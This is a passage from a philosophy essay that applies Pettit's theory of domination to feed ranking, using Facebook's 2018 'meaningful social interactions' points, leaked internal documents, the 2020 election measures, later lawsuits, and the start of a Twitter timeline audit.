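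Ordinary usage also gives the intention view less support than one might expect. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who learns that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and wants the profits. Of the people who heard this version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Others heard that the programme would help the environment, and 77% of them said that he did not help it intentionally, although he cared just as little. Many people, then, already call a bad side effect intentional when the person who caused it foresaw it and didn't care. They may be using a broad idea of intention, or their disapproval of the chairman may be affecting how they describe his state of mind.

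On the responsibility view, we have to decide whether the dictator ought to have asked about roads before we can decide whether the dictator made anyone less free. This is a problem for anyone who shares Pettit's aim that people with different values should be able to agree on who dominates whom, because they will not always agree on who ought to have checked what. The any-constraint view avoids this problem, and it fits the experience of someone stuck in the valley, who can't get to market whatever buried the road. But it counts obstruction by a tyrant and obstruction by a landslide as the same kind of loss. For feeds, it would mean that a user who missed the library vote lost freedom even if the feed was chronological and the neighbour had posted at four in the morning.

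All three views concern constraints that already exist, whereas Pettit's theory concerns power. On his account, the dictator's subjects were unfree before anyone thought of a reservoir, because the dictator could have flooded any road for any reason. Pettit can therefore condemn the indifferent dictator without deciding whether the flood itself reduced anyone's freedom. But domination is subjection to a power of interference, so he still has to say whether interference must be intentional.

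### Pettit's wording since 1996

Pettit's earliest wording is the strictest. In *Freedom as Antipower*, as quoted by Hamilton, he says interference must involve "a more or less intentional attempt to worsen an agent's situation of choice". He excludes accidents, such as getting in someone's way or happening to compete with them for scarce goods.

For Pettit, intention is part of what makes an act interference at all, and whether the act is just is a separate question. Hamilton takes the intention requirement as a rule about when interference is unjust, and gives the example of a train passenger who unknowingly takes somebody's favourite seat. Pettit says that you interfere with someone if you deliberately occupy the only free phone box to stop them making a call, even if you have every right to be there. You also interfere with a rival trader if you cut your prices to take their customers,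 although a market economy tolerates it. A company could therefore interfere with its users without doing anything wrong.

The rival traders are a useful comparison because posts compete for the few places near the top of a feed. A friend whose holiday photograph pushes the library notice down merely happens to compete with the neighbour. The company, by contrast, deliberately chooses the rules of the competition, though it does not choose that the neighbour should lose. On the 1996 wording, it is doubtful whether everyday ranking amounts to interference.

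In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit kept the words "more or less intentional" but required only that the act be one for which we could sensibly accuse someone of negligence. This loosened the requirement considerably, because negligent people do not usually intend the harm they do. He still wanted some such requirement, to distinguish protecting people against one another from protecting them against chance, incapacity and scarcity. In *Freedom and Probability* (2008), his reply to the philosophers Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, he used the phrase "intentional or quasi-intentional".

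The 2026 definition of interference does not mention intention, but in a note to it Pettit names Van Parijs as an opponent for holding that an agent can interfere unknowingly. Pettit seems to have replaced intention, his 1996 criterion, with knowledge, though he announces no change and may always have meant the words "more or less" to leave room for this. In the valley example, a dictator who floods the road for electricity after hearing the engineers' warning is a borderline case of interference under the 1996 wording but a clear one under the 2026 wording.

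In the 2026 paper, Pettit also says that one agent can dominate another through the power "to act with negligent indifference to their interests", as well as through the power to inflict harm or to break a contract. Later he discusses people who lose out from a government decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes. If the government does not dominate them, they should have reason to think that they were unlucky and that the decision did not depend on the authorities' hostility, which he explains as "an ill or indifferent will on their part". This comes close to Hindriks's claim that indifference can be as disrespectful as malice, although Pettit applies the test to governments and doesn't say that companies must pass it.

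He only partly follows the responsibility view, because he does not make unfreedom depend on blame. In the 2026 paper, people can have a complaint about domination even if nobody has wronged them, and they can address it to the state as the bystander best placed to put things right. One of his examples is a new technology that makes people's skills worthless. Nobody intends this, but those affected may have to accept contracts that leave them at an employer's mercy. A town whose newspaper closed because its advertisers moved online could be in a similar position. Perhaps nobody intended or is to blame for the residents' dependence on a feed for council news, but whoever controls the feed has a power over them that it would not have had while the newspaper was printing.

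### Four things a company might mean

A company that denies intent could mean that it has no wish to dominate anyone, intended no harm, did not know what its ranking was doing, or did not know it had the power to do it. Some of these excuses are much stronger than others.

A person can dominate others without wishing to. Pettit's example in the 2026 paper is Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose power over his wife Nora comes from law and custom. Even if Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted his power, Nora would still live under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) makes the similar point that a man who rejects patriarchy and works against it may still have unjust power over women because of what his position allows him to do. A chief executive who sincerely wished that the company mattered less to public debate would be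 in the same position.

Pettit requires intention for acts of interference, but domination requires only the capacity for such acts, so a company that intends no harm may still dominate its users. A company that has never tried to bury anyone's posts could decide to do so tomorrow. Pettit does require the capacity to be ready for use. He illustrates this with the joke about a man who, when asked whether he plays the piano, says that he doesn't know because he has never tried. A company with working ranking controls and staff who regularly adjust them has a capacity that is ready for use.

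The excuse would defeat a charge of domination only if the company could do harm only as a by-product. A company that could change the weight on comments, but couldn't tell which people or subjects would lose by it, could make many users' feeds worse without being able to target any of them. Real platforms can target. Even without access to X's own systems, the researchers who rearranged its feed with a browser extension could pick out hostile political posts and move them up or down.

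Intention still matters to what users can complain about. If everyday ranking is interference, they can complain about what the company does to them now, and otherwise only about what it could do. An omission might count as interference. In the 1996 article, Pettit says that a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine almost certainly interferes with the patient. Context matters, since we expect pharmacists to sell medicines. Failing to show the library notice to people who followed the neighbour to hear from them is a little like the pharmacist's refusal, but failing to show it to strangers is not.

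Not knowing the effect is the hardest of the four to assess. Suppose engineers raise the weight on comments because they want more conversation. Notices about council meetings then rank lower, because people tend to read them without commenting, and nobody at the company checks. In one sense the company, like the dictator who never asked about roads, has not knowingly done anything to the neighbour. If interference must be knowing, as Pettit's 2026 note implies, this looks like an accident. But Pettit also treats a power of negligent indifference as dominating, and negligent people often do not know the harm they do.

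The two passages are consistent if Pettit requires people to know that they hold the power, but not to know each of its effects. The engineers know that a new weight will disadvantage some kinds of post. They also know that they haven't checked which kinds, and that nobody will penalise them for this. So they know they can be careless with other people's interests without being penalised. Pettit doesn't spell this reading out, but without it the passage on negligent indifference would be hard to explain. The reading leaves open how much checking is enough, a question courts also face in negligence cases.

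Ignorance of this kind does not usually last, because companies measure the effects of their changes. Once staff know that council notices have dropped in the ranking, and managers keep the weight anyway because comments have gone up, the managers are in the position of the dictator who heard the engineers' warning. The question is then who in the company knew what, and when. Facebook's internal documents show this in unusual detail for one ranking change.

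Only an agent that does not know about its power has a complete defence against the charge of domination. Pettit said in 1996 that an agent has a merely virtual capacity if it would be able to interfere once it noticed a potential victim or a means of reaching them. He said this was not yet domination. His 2026 distinction between a material power and a power of interference has the same result. Suppose a volunteer runs a town's online forum on software with a hidden setting that sinks every post by a chosen member. The volunteer has never read the manual and does not know about the setting. On Pettit's account, the volunteer does not yet dominate the members but will after reading the manual, even though nothing about the software or the members will have changed.

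This is a strange result, especially since Pettit does not require the victims to know anything. Niko Kolodny, the political philosopher whose criticisms Pettit answers in the 2026 paper, objects that an agent's ignorance is hardly an external constraint on it, and that such a power is likely to come to light. Pettit considers the first point irrelevant. He accepts the second, but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists. His reply is consistent with the rest of his theory, though it seems to let a company benefit from not looking too closely at what its systems can do. That benefit may be limited, because managers who tell their staff not to investigate something usually suspect what they would find.

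The condition makes more sense in the cases where Pettit needs it most, such as his example of a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would back them up in taunting a newcomer or ordering the newcomer out, the customers dominate the newcomer as a group. They don't if none of them knows that the others share their hostility. Knowledge is part of their power because nobody would dare to start without it. Requiring it lets Pettit avoid the conclusion that everyone is at the mercy of every crowd that might form. A single company with a single set of controls doesn't need such mutual assurance, so the case for excusing its ignorance is weaker.

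Large platforms could not use this defence anyway. Meta almost certainly knew it could move a chosen kind of political content down the feed when it made its emergency changes to Facebook's ranking after the 2020 election. The defence is more plausible for a specific use of the controls that the company has not discovered. If one engineer found a way to sink posts by particular people and told nobody, the company arguably would not know about the power, so on Pettit's definitions the engineer would be the dominator, at least until a manager found out.

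### Whether an algorithm can dominate

Another defence of the company is that nobody's will determines the order of a feed, because software does the ranking. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that automated decisions can reduce domination in government. As Hamilton summarises their case, algorithms have no will or intentions and so cannot dominate, they remove the need for officials to use discretion in applying a law or policy, and they are free of biases caused by mood, hunger or pride.

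If only agents can dominate and an algorithm has no will, then the algorithm does not dominate anyone, but someone may still dominate people through it. A master who replaced a whip with a machine that delivered the same lashes on a timetable would still be a master, because the master set the timetable and could change it.

An algorithm does remove some discretion. An editor who arranged posts by hand could hide the neighbour's notice out of dislike without anyone finding out, whereas a recommender applies the same weights to the neighbour as to everyone else. But the team that runs the recommender still chooses the weights, and that choice affects every user at once. Users are better off if it is easier to hold one team to account for a formula than hundreds of editors for their separate decisions. It might well be, if outsiders could see the formula and had some power over the team.

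Mood and hunger are less relevant. They make a decision-maker unpredictable, which people have good reason to dislike, but a master who applies the same rules every day dominates his slaves as much as a moody one does.

Sparks and Jayaram conclude that automation could reduce domination under the right conditions, but not by itself. In their example, a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. They want citizens to have equal influence over the people who run the bank, so that borrowers could contest a refusal and the algorithm would not merely pass on what its makers want. A company therefore cannot rely on their conclusion just because software ranks its posts. It would have to show that its users can influence the people who choose the ranking weights.

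In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2023) ask whether a computer system could be said to dominate couriers and drivers for companies such as Deliveroo and Uber. The companies' software can assign the task, the route, the time allowed and the rate of pay, and it can seem to the workers that no human manager is giving them orders. Muldoon and Raekstad answer that the algorithms sustain a system in which the company's owners and managers dominate the workers. This works as a reply to Sparks and Jayaram's point about wills, because the people the software serves have wills even if the software does not. Neither pair was writing in answer to the other.

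Their definition is looser than this answer because it leaves open who holds the power. They say algorithmic domination occurs when someone is subject to "an uncontrolled power, the operations of which are determined by an algorithm". On Pettit's account, the holder has to be an agent, such as an owner or manager. The comparison with feeds is also imperfect, because a courier who refuses the app's terms loses income, while most feed users would not. People who make their living from posts are closer to the couriers, since a change in the ranking can cut their income without explanation.

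Some philosophers would drop the requirement that domination involve an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economist Yanis Varoufakis on warehouses where algorithms set workloads, cut paid hours and dismiss people, and where workers usually have no way to contest the outcome. It suggests that these workers may be dominated without anyone dominating them. Philosophers such as Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan argue more generally that systems of law, custom and belief can dominate people even when no person or group does. Republicans usually reply that agents dominate through such systems, which make domination possible but do not themselves dominate. This seems to describe the warehouse better, since somebody bought the software and could switch it off. If nobody could switch it off, the reply would be much less convincing, because the workers would be just as helpless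 but Pettit would have to treat their situation as a misfortune, like bad weather, rather than as domination.

### The company and the recommender as agents

Pettit (2026) defines an agent as something that reliably brings about an effect, guided by its representations of changing circumstances. This definition covers plan-takers as well as plan-makers. A plan-taker has a ready response for each of a limited number of situations and only has to recognise which one has arisen. Pettit's example is life-savers on a beach, who know what to do if a current carries a swimmer out to sea or a swimmer gets cramp in deep water.

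The company is a plan-maker because it can work out what to do in new situations. If a rival's short videos start to draw its users away, it can add its own videos, buy the rival, pay popular performers to move, or change what its recommender promotes. Pettit also says that a collective can dominate if it can use interference to control how people exercise their basic liberties. A company that could rank every post about a council vote too low for residents to see comes close to that, at least where they depend on its feed for such news.

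The recommender is a less obvious agent, but it may be one. Suppose a user loses interest in football and takes up gardening. The user stops responding to football posts, the models predict less engagement with them, and the feed soon fills with gardening posts. Nobody at the company noticed the change or responded to it. The recommender kept the user engaged in new circumstances by using predictions that represent the user. That seems to satisfy the definition, which does not require consciousness or anything like a human mind.

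The recommender would be a plan-taker, though, since it applies one procedure, scoring and sorting, to whatever posts arrive. It cannot decide that the company needs a video service. In earlier work Pettit denied that a team of plan-takers had a will, which would have made it easier to dismiss the recommender. He sets that restriction aside in the 2026 paper and says that life-savers would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. The recommender has a similar job, since it decides which posts are fit to be seen.

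The recommender nevertheless fails Pettit's test for a dominator, because it does not represent what it can do to people. It may estimate that a certain user has a 2% chance of commenting on the library notice, but an ordinary recommender does not represent the user's option of going to the meeting, or its own ability to keep that option from coming up. At most it has a material power, and it cannot use that power at will because it cannot change its own weights. It is more like an overseer who carries out the master's orders to the letter than like the master. A system that could reason about its hold over users, and choose between ways of using it, would be harder to rule out. But slaves whose master hires a clever overseer with some discretion still have the master to fear, as well as the overseer.

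Finally, the company could blame the market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of Karl Marx, by the political theorist William Clare Roberts, on which market forces work rather like a master. Producers must make whatever is most profitable or lose their place to others who do. An executive could likewise argue that a feed that held people's attention less well would lose them to a rival. If competition really fixed every weight, the company would have no more control over the feed than the recommender does. Pettit could then identify no dominator, because a market is not an agent.

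Competition does not seem to constrain companies so much. Meta made its emergency changes without losing Facebook's place in the market, and could let them lapse when it chose. Even a company that had to avoid any fall in engagement could still treat posts that produce hardly any as it liked. Few people were going to like or comment on the library notice, so the company could bury it with almost no loss of engagement.

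## What a company knew: Facebook's 2018 ranking change

On 11 January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change to the News Feed, the ranked list of posts that people see when they open Facebook. The company would give more weight to posts from friends and family and less to posts from businesses, brands and the media. To explain the change, he cited research suggesting that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for our well-being (GBH, 2018).

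Outsiders would normally have learned little more than that. But in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large collection of internal documents to Congress and the US financial regulator, and journalists obtained copies. They include the points that Facebook awarded for each kind of interaction, its researchers' warnings about the results, and notes on which repairs its managers accepted. (The company renamed itself Meta that October.)

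### Two reasons for one change

In public, Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He said that watching videos passively seemed worse for people than talking to one another, so Facebook would encourage talking, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told CNN that the company had been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing meaningful interactions.

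Facebook also had a reason for the change that it publicised less, Hagey and Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users would eventually stop coming. They never really worked out the cause, but suspected that professional video was crowding out ordinary people's posts. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote financial disclosures in which Facebook warned investors for years that revenue could suffer if users became less engaged.

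The two reasons are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. If that was right, the same change could benefit both users and shareholders. Once the results came in, however, managers had to decide whose interests came first.

### What a comment was worth

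Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to decide how many points each interaction should earn. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 that sets out the point values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
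| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report the same values for likes, reactions and comments, but different ones for event replies.

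Strictly speaking, the points measured how well the feed was doing. Facebook added up the interactions that posts produced and organised the News Feed to produce as many points as possible. But a recommender with that goal has to favour posts it predicts will earn points, so a simplified example can use the points as the weights.

The following posts and probabilities are invented. Post A is a photograph of a friend's new kitchen, and post B is an acquaintance's demand that the council ban cyclists from the main road. Only likes and long comments count.

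| | Chance of a like | Chance of a long comment | Score if a comment is worth 30 | Score if a comment is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

At Facebook's value of 30 points for a comment, post A (the friend's kitchen) scores 0.20 + (30 × 0.005) = 0.35 and post B (the argument about cyclists) scores 0.05 + (30 × 0.03) = 0.95, so post B ranks first. If a comment is worth only 5 points, post A ranks first. The order flips at 6 points. The closeness multipliers can also change the order. With a comment worth 30 points, post B's score falls to 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 if it comes from a stranger, which puts it behind post A. If it comes from a member of the same group, it scores 0.475 and stays ahead.

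Under these rules, a long insult earns as many points as a long message of congratulation, and a notice that people read without replying earns none.

Facebook consulted its users about the point values by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries on which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who responded to them than about the form of the response, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also looked at experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write. So the points combined what people said they valued with what would get them to post more, which Facebook wanted for its own reasons. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the research seemed quite limited, because the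 internal note did not mention asking people about the content of their own posts or the comments they might leave on other people's.

A Facebook spokeswoman denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying that the company had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking. She also said that Facebook tested the new scale on some users three times before launching it. The company seems to have taken more care than its critics sometimes suggest. But it chose the survey questions, decided what the answers meant and was free to ignore them. This makes the survey closer to advice than to what Pettit requires, which is that power be *forced* to track people's interests and opinions.

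### Angry posts and negative campaigns

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was now spreading best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of that year, so Peretti had a commercial reason to dislike the new ranking.

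Facebook's own staff found signs of the same thing. In November 2018 a researcher reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, since a story about a terrible crime will attract angry comments and clicks under any ranking. The researcher worried more that some publishers would notice the pattern and write for it. Other data scientists found that false, toxic and violent material was far too common among reshared posts, and concluded that the weight on reshares was making angry voices louder.

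In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in several countries had complained about the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that they used harsh attacks on opponents because these got the most engagement. Some European parties said that they had moved their policy positions towards whatever did well on Facebook.

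These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has turned nasty has reason to blame someone else. But parties rarely volunteer that an algorithm shapes their policies. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a firm that found a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. The count began after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, and those clashes could explain much of the rise.

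The better evidence comes from tests. When Facebook reduced one of the boosts for reshared posts on civic and health subjects, less false content spread. Because the company had changed the ranking, it could attribute at least that part of the problem to the ranking rather than to human nature or the news.

The ranking change had some benefits. Posts shared by close connections turned out to be more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The 2020 experiments on users' feeds also give no reason to think that ranking alone explains those divisions. But the staff did know that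 the new ranking rewarded provocative posts, and that publishers and parties were responding by making more of them.

For the parties, this looks like what Pettit calls replacing an option. A party could still post a sober statement about pensions, but engagement with such posts had fallen dramatically. To reach as many people as before, it would have to attack someone, though it could refuse to. Like the neighbour with the library notice, the party has more to complain about if the statement no longer reached its own followers.

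### Repairs that Facebook made or refused

One part of the new algorithm, which staff called "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the models predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Facebook removed the downstream boost for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity (the company's term for its work against harmful and false content), wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) that a similar phase-out for posts about politics and social issues began in late 2019.

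Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of post. According to her April 2020 memo, he was willing to test it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". So the measure meant to represent users' well-being had become a reason not to make a change that staff thought would be good for users. Zuckerberg therefore knew about the problem by April 2020 at the latest, about eighteen months after Peretti's email. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects like politics the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

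Another team asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad", as Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported in the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020). The team trained a model to predict these answers and moved the worst posts down. This reduced the number of objectionable posts in people's feeds, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which demoted a larger set of posts less severely. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but people used Facebook as much as before, and the company approved this version.

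This is the clearest of the cases because the company had two working versions and an internal summary of why it preferred one. The team wrote that the first set of results was good except for the drop in sessions, the number of times users opened Facebook. Facebook had also asked users what they wanted, which weakens the defence that people who open an app less often may be getting less out of it. That defence depends on visits being a reliable sign of what users want.

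Managers rejected other fixes for political reasons. In an internal post from August 2019, an employee wrote that, to avoid accusations of bias against conservatives, Facebook had dropped an update that would have favoured high-quality news. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin add in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that the quality ratings came from polls of Facebook's users. Roose and colleagues report two similar cases from 2020: a tool that would have told people when they had interacted with false news, and another that would have demoted pages whose posts drew large numbers of hateful comments. Their sources said that policy executives blocked the first and restricted the second to groups because the measures would have most affected right-wing publishers or their readers.

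Rosen disputed this. He said the notification tool had worked less well than Facebook had hoped, and that demoting pages for the comments under their posts could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, or let opponents sabotage a page by filling it with abuse. These objections are reasonable, and the sources for the claims he disputed were anonymous. The 2019 post is harder to dismiss because an employee wrote it for colleagues.

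If the post is accurate, Facebook's power over the feed was limited, since politicians could punish the company for some uses of it. But this constraint did not make the company follow its users' opinions. Facebook had polled users about which news sources they trusted, then set their answers aside because of what a few powerful people might say.

The angry reaction, a small red face that users can click instead of "like", earned five points at launch, the same as any other reaction. By September 2020 Facebook had reduced it to 1.5 and planned to cut it to zero from about 1 October. In a proposal dated 31 July, staff said they had consulted the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Concern about reputation was a weak check here, because hardly anyone outside the company knew how many points an angry reaction was worth. Facebook took more than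 two and a half years to get from five points to zero, although it could have changed the number at any time.

### The 2020 election

Facebook had prepared emergency "break the glass" measures in case Americans disputed the result of the presidential election. They were among the temporary changes that complicated the 2020 feed experiments. Rosen gives two examples. Facebook limited the spread of live videos that its systems predicted might concern the election. It also lowered the confidence level required to automatically remove posts that probably broke its rules, before any reviewer had looked at them.

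Roose and colleagues describe another in more detail. Facebook kept a secret score for each news publisher, based on signals about the quality of its journalism. The score normally played only a minor part in ranking. A few days after the election, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about it were going viral, and he agreed to give the score more weight. CNN, the *New York Times* and NPR became more visible, while highly partisan pages on the right and left, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible.

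Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent, and Deccan Herald reported in December that the company had confirmed reversing the boost for higher-quality publishers. Rosen later wrote that Facebook had kept many of the other measures until Inauguration Day in January 2021. He explained that Facebook used temporary measures because a surge of activity might have overwhelmed the systems that enforce its ordinary rules.

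That may have been sensible, and many people would say Facebook should have kept the quality boost. But for Pettit it doesn't matter much whether the company used its power well that month. One executive could make some publishers more prominent and others less so across the country, using a score they had never seen, and the company could undo the change a few weeks later. Neither the readers nor the publishers that gained had any more control over the decision than the publishers that lost, and keeping the boost would not have changed that.

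Facebook also reduced political content more generally in the months before the election. According to Cameron and colleagues, it did not announce all of these changes, and the general reduction became public only a week before the vote, apparently because Zuckerberg was answering questions under oath. Until then, someone whose political posts were reaching fewer people could not have known whether readers had lost interest or the company had changed the ranking.

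### Meta's answer to the leak

Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of global affairs, replied to the *Journal*'s articles within days in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). He accuses the newspaper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" to make difficult questions look as if they had only one right answer, and denies that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. Some proposals are worth adopting and others have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so the company was not necessarily wrong to refuse something a researcher suggested.

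This warning is fair, because a whistleblower chose the documents, journalists chose among them, and researchers whose job is to look for problems will write a lot about problems. But Clegg concedes in his reply that Facebook weighed the costs and benefits of each proposal and then decided. That matters for Pettit's test because, even if Facebook struck every balance correctly, the people whose feeds were at stake took no part in the decision.

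Zuckerberg made a different argument in a note to employees in October 2021, which GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* (2021) reprints in full. He wrote that Facebook introduced MSI knowing that people would spend less time on the site, and that a company that put profit first would not have done that. He called it "deeply illogical" to suppose that Facebook promotes anger for money, because advertisers don't want their ads next to angry posts.

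The reports conflict on whether people spent less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the things that rose during 2018. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. They could both be true, because the first covers all of Facebook and the second only the feed, but the feed accounts for most of the time people spend on Facebook.

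Even if time spent on Facebook did fall, the company also cared about other kinds of engagement. The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Facebook may have accepted some loss of time to keep its users active, which could be good for them and for the business. The point about advertisers is sound, but it shows only that Facebook had a reason not to want angry posts. The company had just as little reason to want divisive posts that embarrassed it in public, and it got those as well.

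Zuckerberg is probably right about motive. Nothing in the documents that journalists have described suggests that anyone at Facebook set out to make people angry, and James Barnes, a former employee, told the *Journal* that the company had hoped to bring people closer together and did not understand how the change might backfire. On Pettit's account, though, power can be arbitrary even when the motives behind it are good. If Zuckerberg's description is accurate, one man concluded that a different feed would be better for more than two billion people, and Facebook changed their feeds accordingly. Zuckerberg wrote in the same note that private companies should not make all such decisions alone, and that Congress was the right body to weigh some of them.

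### Documents from the courts

The leak also led to lawsuits. A group of US states investigated the company after the *Journal* and other newspapers published their reports, and 29 states sued in 2023 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). School districts brought claims in the same federal court. Courts have since released many more internal documents and hours of testimony, mostly about teenagers and Instagram rather than the 2018 points, but they help to explain why managers cared so much about small losses of engagement.

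In November 2025 the school districts' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief arguing that their case should go to trial. Its evidence was selected to support one side. Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist who is now a British member of parliament, testified that teams received bonuses for significantly raising engagement. An algorithms expert whom Meta had hired and later withdrew conceded that the company sets a target for revenue per minute that a person spends on Facebook. Managers in such a company don't need bad intentions to refuse a change that makes people visit less often.

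The brief also cites an internal presentation, according to which 17 of the more than 100 product launches for Reels, Instagram's short-video feature, in the first half of 2021 had made the feature less safe. A witness testified that Meta had not tested whether the changes would interact, and saw only later that their combined effect was harmful. This is close to the negligent indifference that Pettit describes, because the company knew it was not checking.

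Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the districts' claim that Meta shut down a 2020 study, Project Mercury, after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely.

A company's leaders may also not know what its staff know. At the states' trial in August 2026, their lawyers revealed that Instagram's in-house counsel had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before showing it to Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, to limit his "litigation exposure risk". Law360's *'News To Me'* takes its title from Mosseri's reply in court. If his reply was true, the head of Instagram didn't know something that its lawyers did. This hardly helps Meta against a charge of domination, because Pettit requires a dominator to know about its power, and Mosseri plainly knew that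 Instagram could change what teenagers saw.

Meta's side draws another lesson from the leak. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury the same month that the company should keep its user research internal, because he had seen how outsiders would misinterpret it. Zuckerberg had warned in 2021 that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them it is safer not to study them. He was probably right about the incentive. But if outsiders learn what a ranking change did only when an employee leaks the research or a court orders its release, they will usually learn too late to object. Most of the public read about the thirty-point comment more than three years after Facebook introduced it.

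The states' trial ended before a jury reached a verdict, when Meta agreed in late August 2026 to pay $17 billion and change how Facebook and Instagram treat children. The terms that Ortutay lists include a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, stronger age checks and parental controls, and limits on features such as "like" counts. These are outside constraints, and Meta accepted them only with a trial under way. None of them sets the weights in the ranking formula, so under this settlement Meta can still decide how much a comment counts in ranking.

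## Whether engagement tracks what users want: the audit of Twitter's timeline

Meta could admit that it alone decides how much a comment counts in ranking and still deny that its power over the feed is arbitrary. It could argue that when it ranks posts for engagement, it is only following its users, whose clicks decide what appears in their feeds. If people stop responding to quarrels, the models predict fewer responses and the quarrels rank lower.

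This defence relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want, often better than their words do. It is easy to say in a survey that you would like more news about the council, whereas reading it takes time that you could spend on something else. People also tend to give researchers the answers they think the researchers want. Engagement is also specific to each user, which suits Pettit's requirement that a private party track the interests of the particular person it interferes with. Relying on engagement also means that nobody at the company has to decide what is good for anyone else.

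Defenders can also argue that the company is forced to track what users want. A company that depends on advertising loses money when people stop looking, so it has to follow their attention whether or not its chief executive is a decent person. If attention shows what people want, the company is unlike the kind master, because it can't ignore its users without losing money.

All of this depends on whether people's engagement matches what they judge to be their interests. One way to find out is to show people the posts that engagement ranking picks for them and ask whether they want to see those posts.

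### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's timeline in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They showed participants both sets mixed in random order and asked the same questions about every tweet, including what its author seemed to feel, how it made the participant feel, and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

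The chronological tweets show what people would have seen from their choice of accounts alone. This matters because a person with an angry timeline may simply follow angry people.

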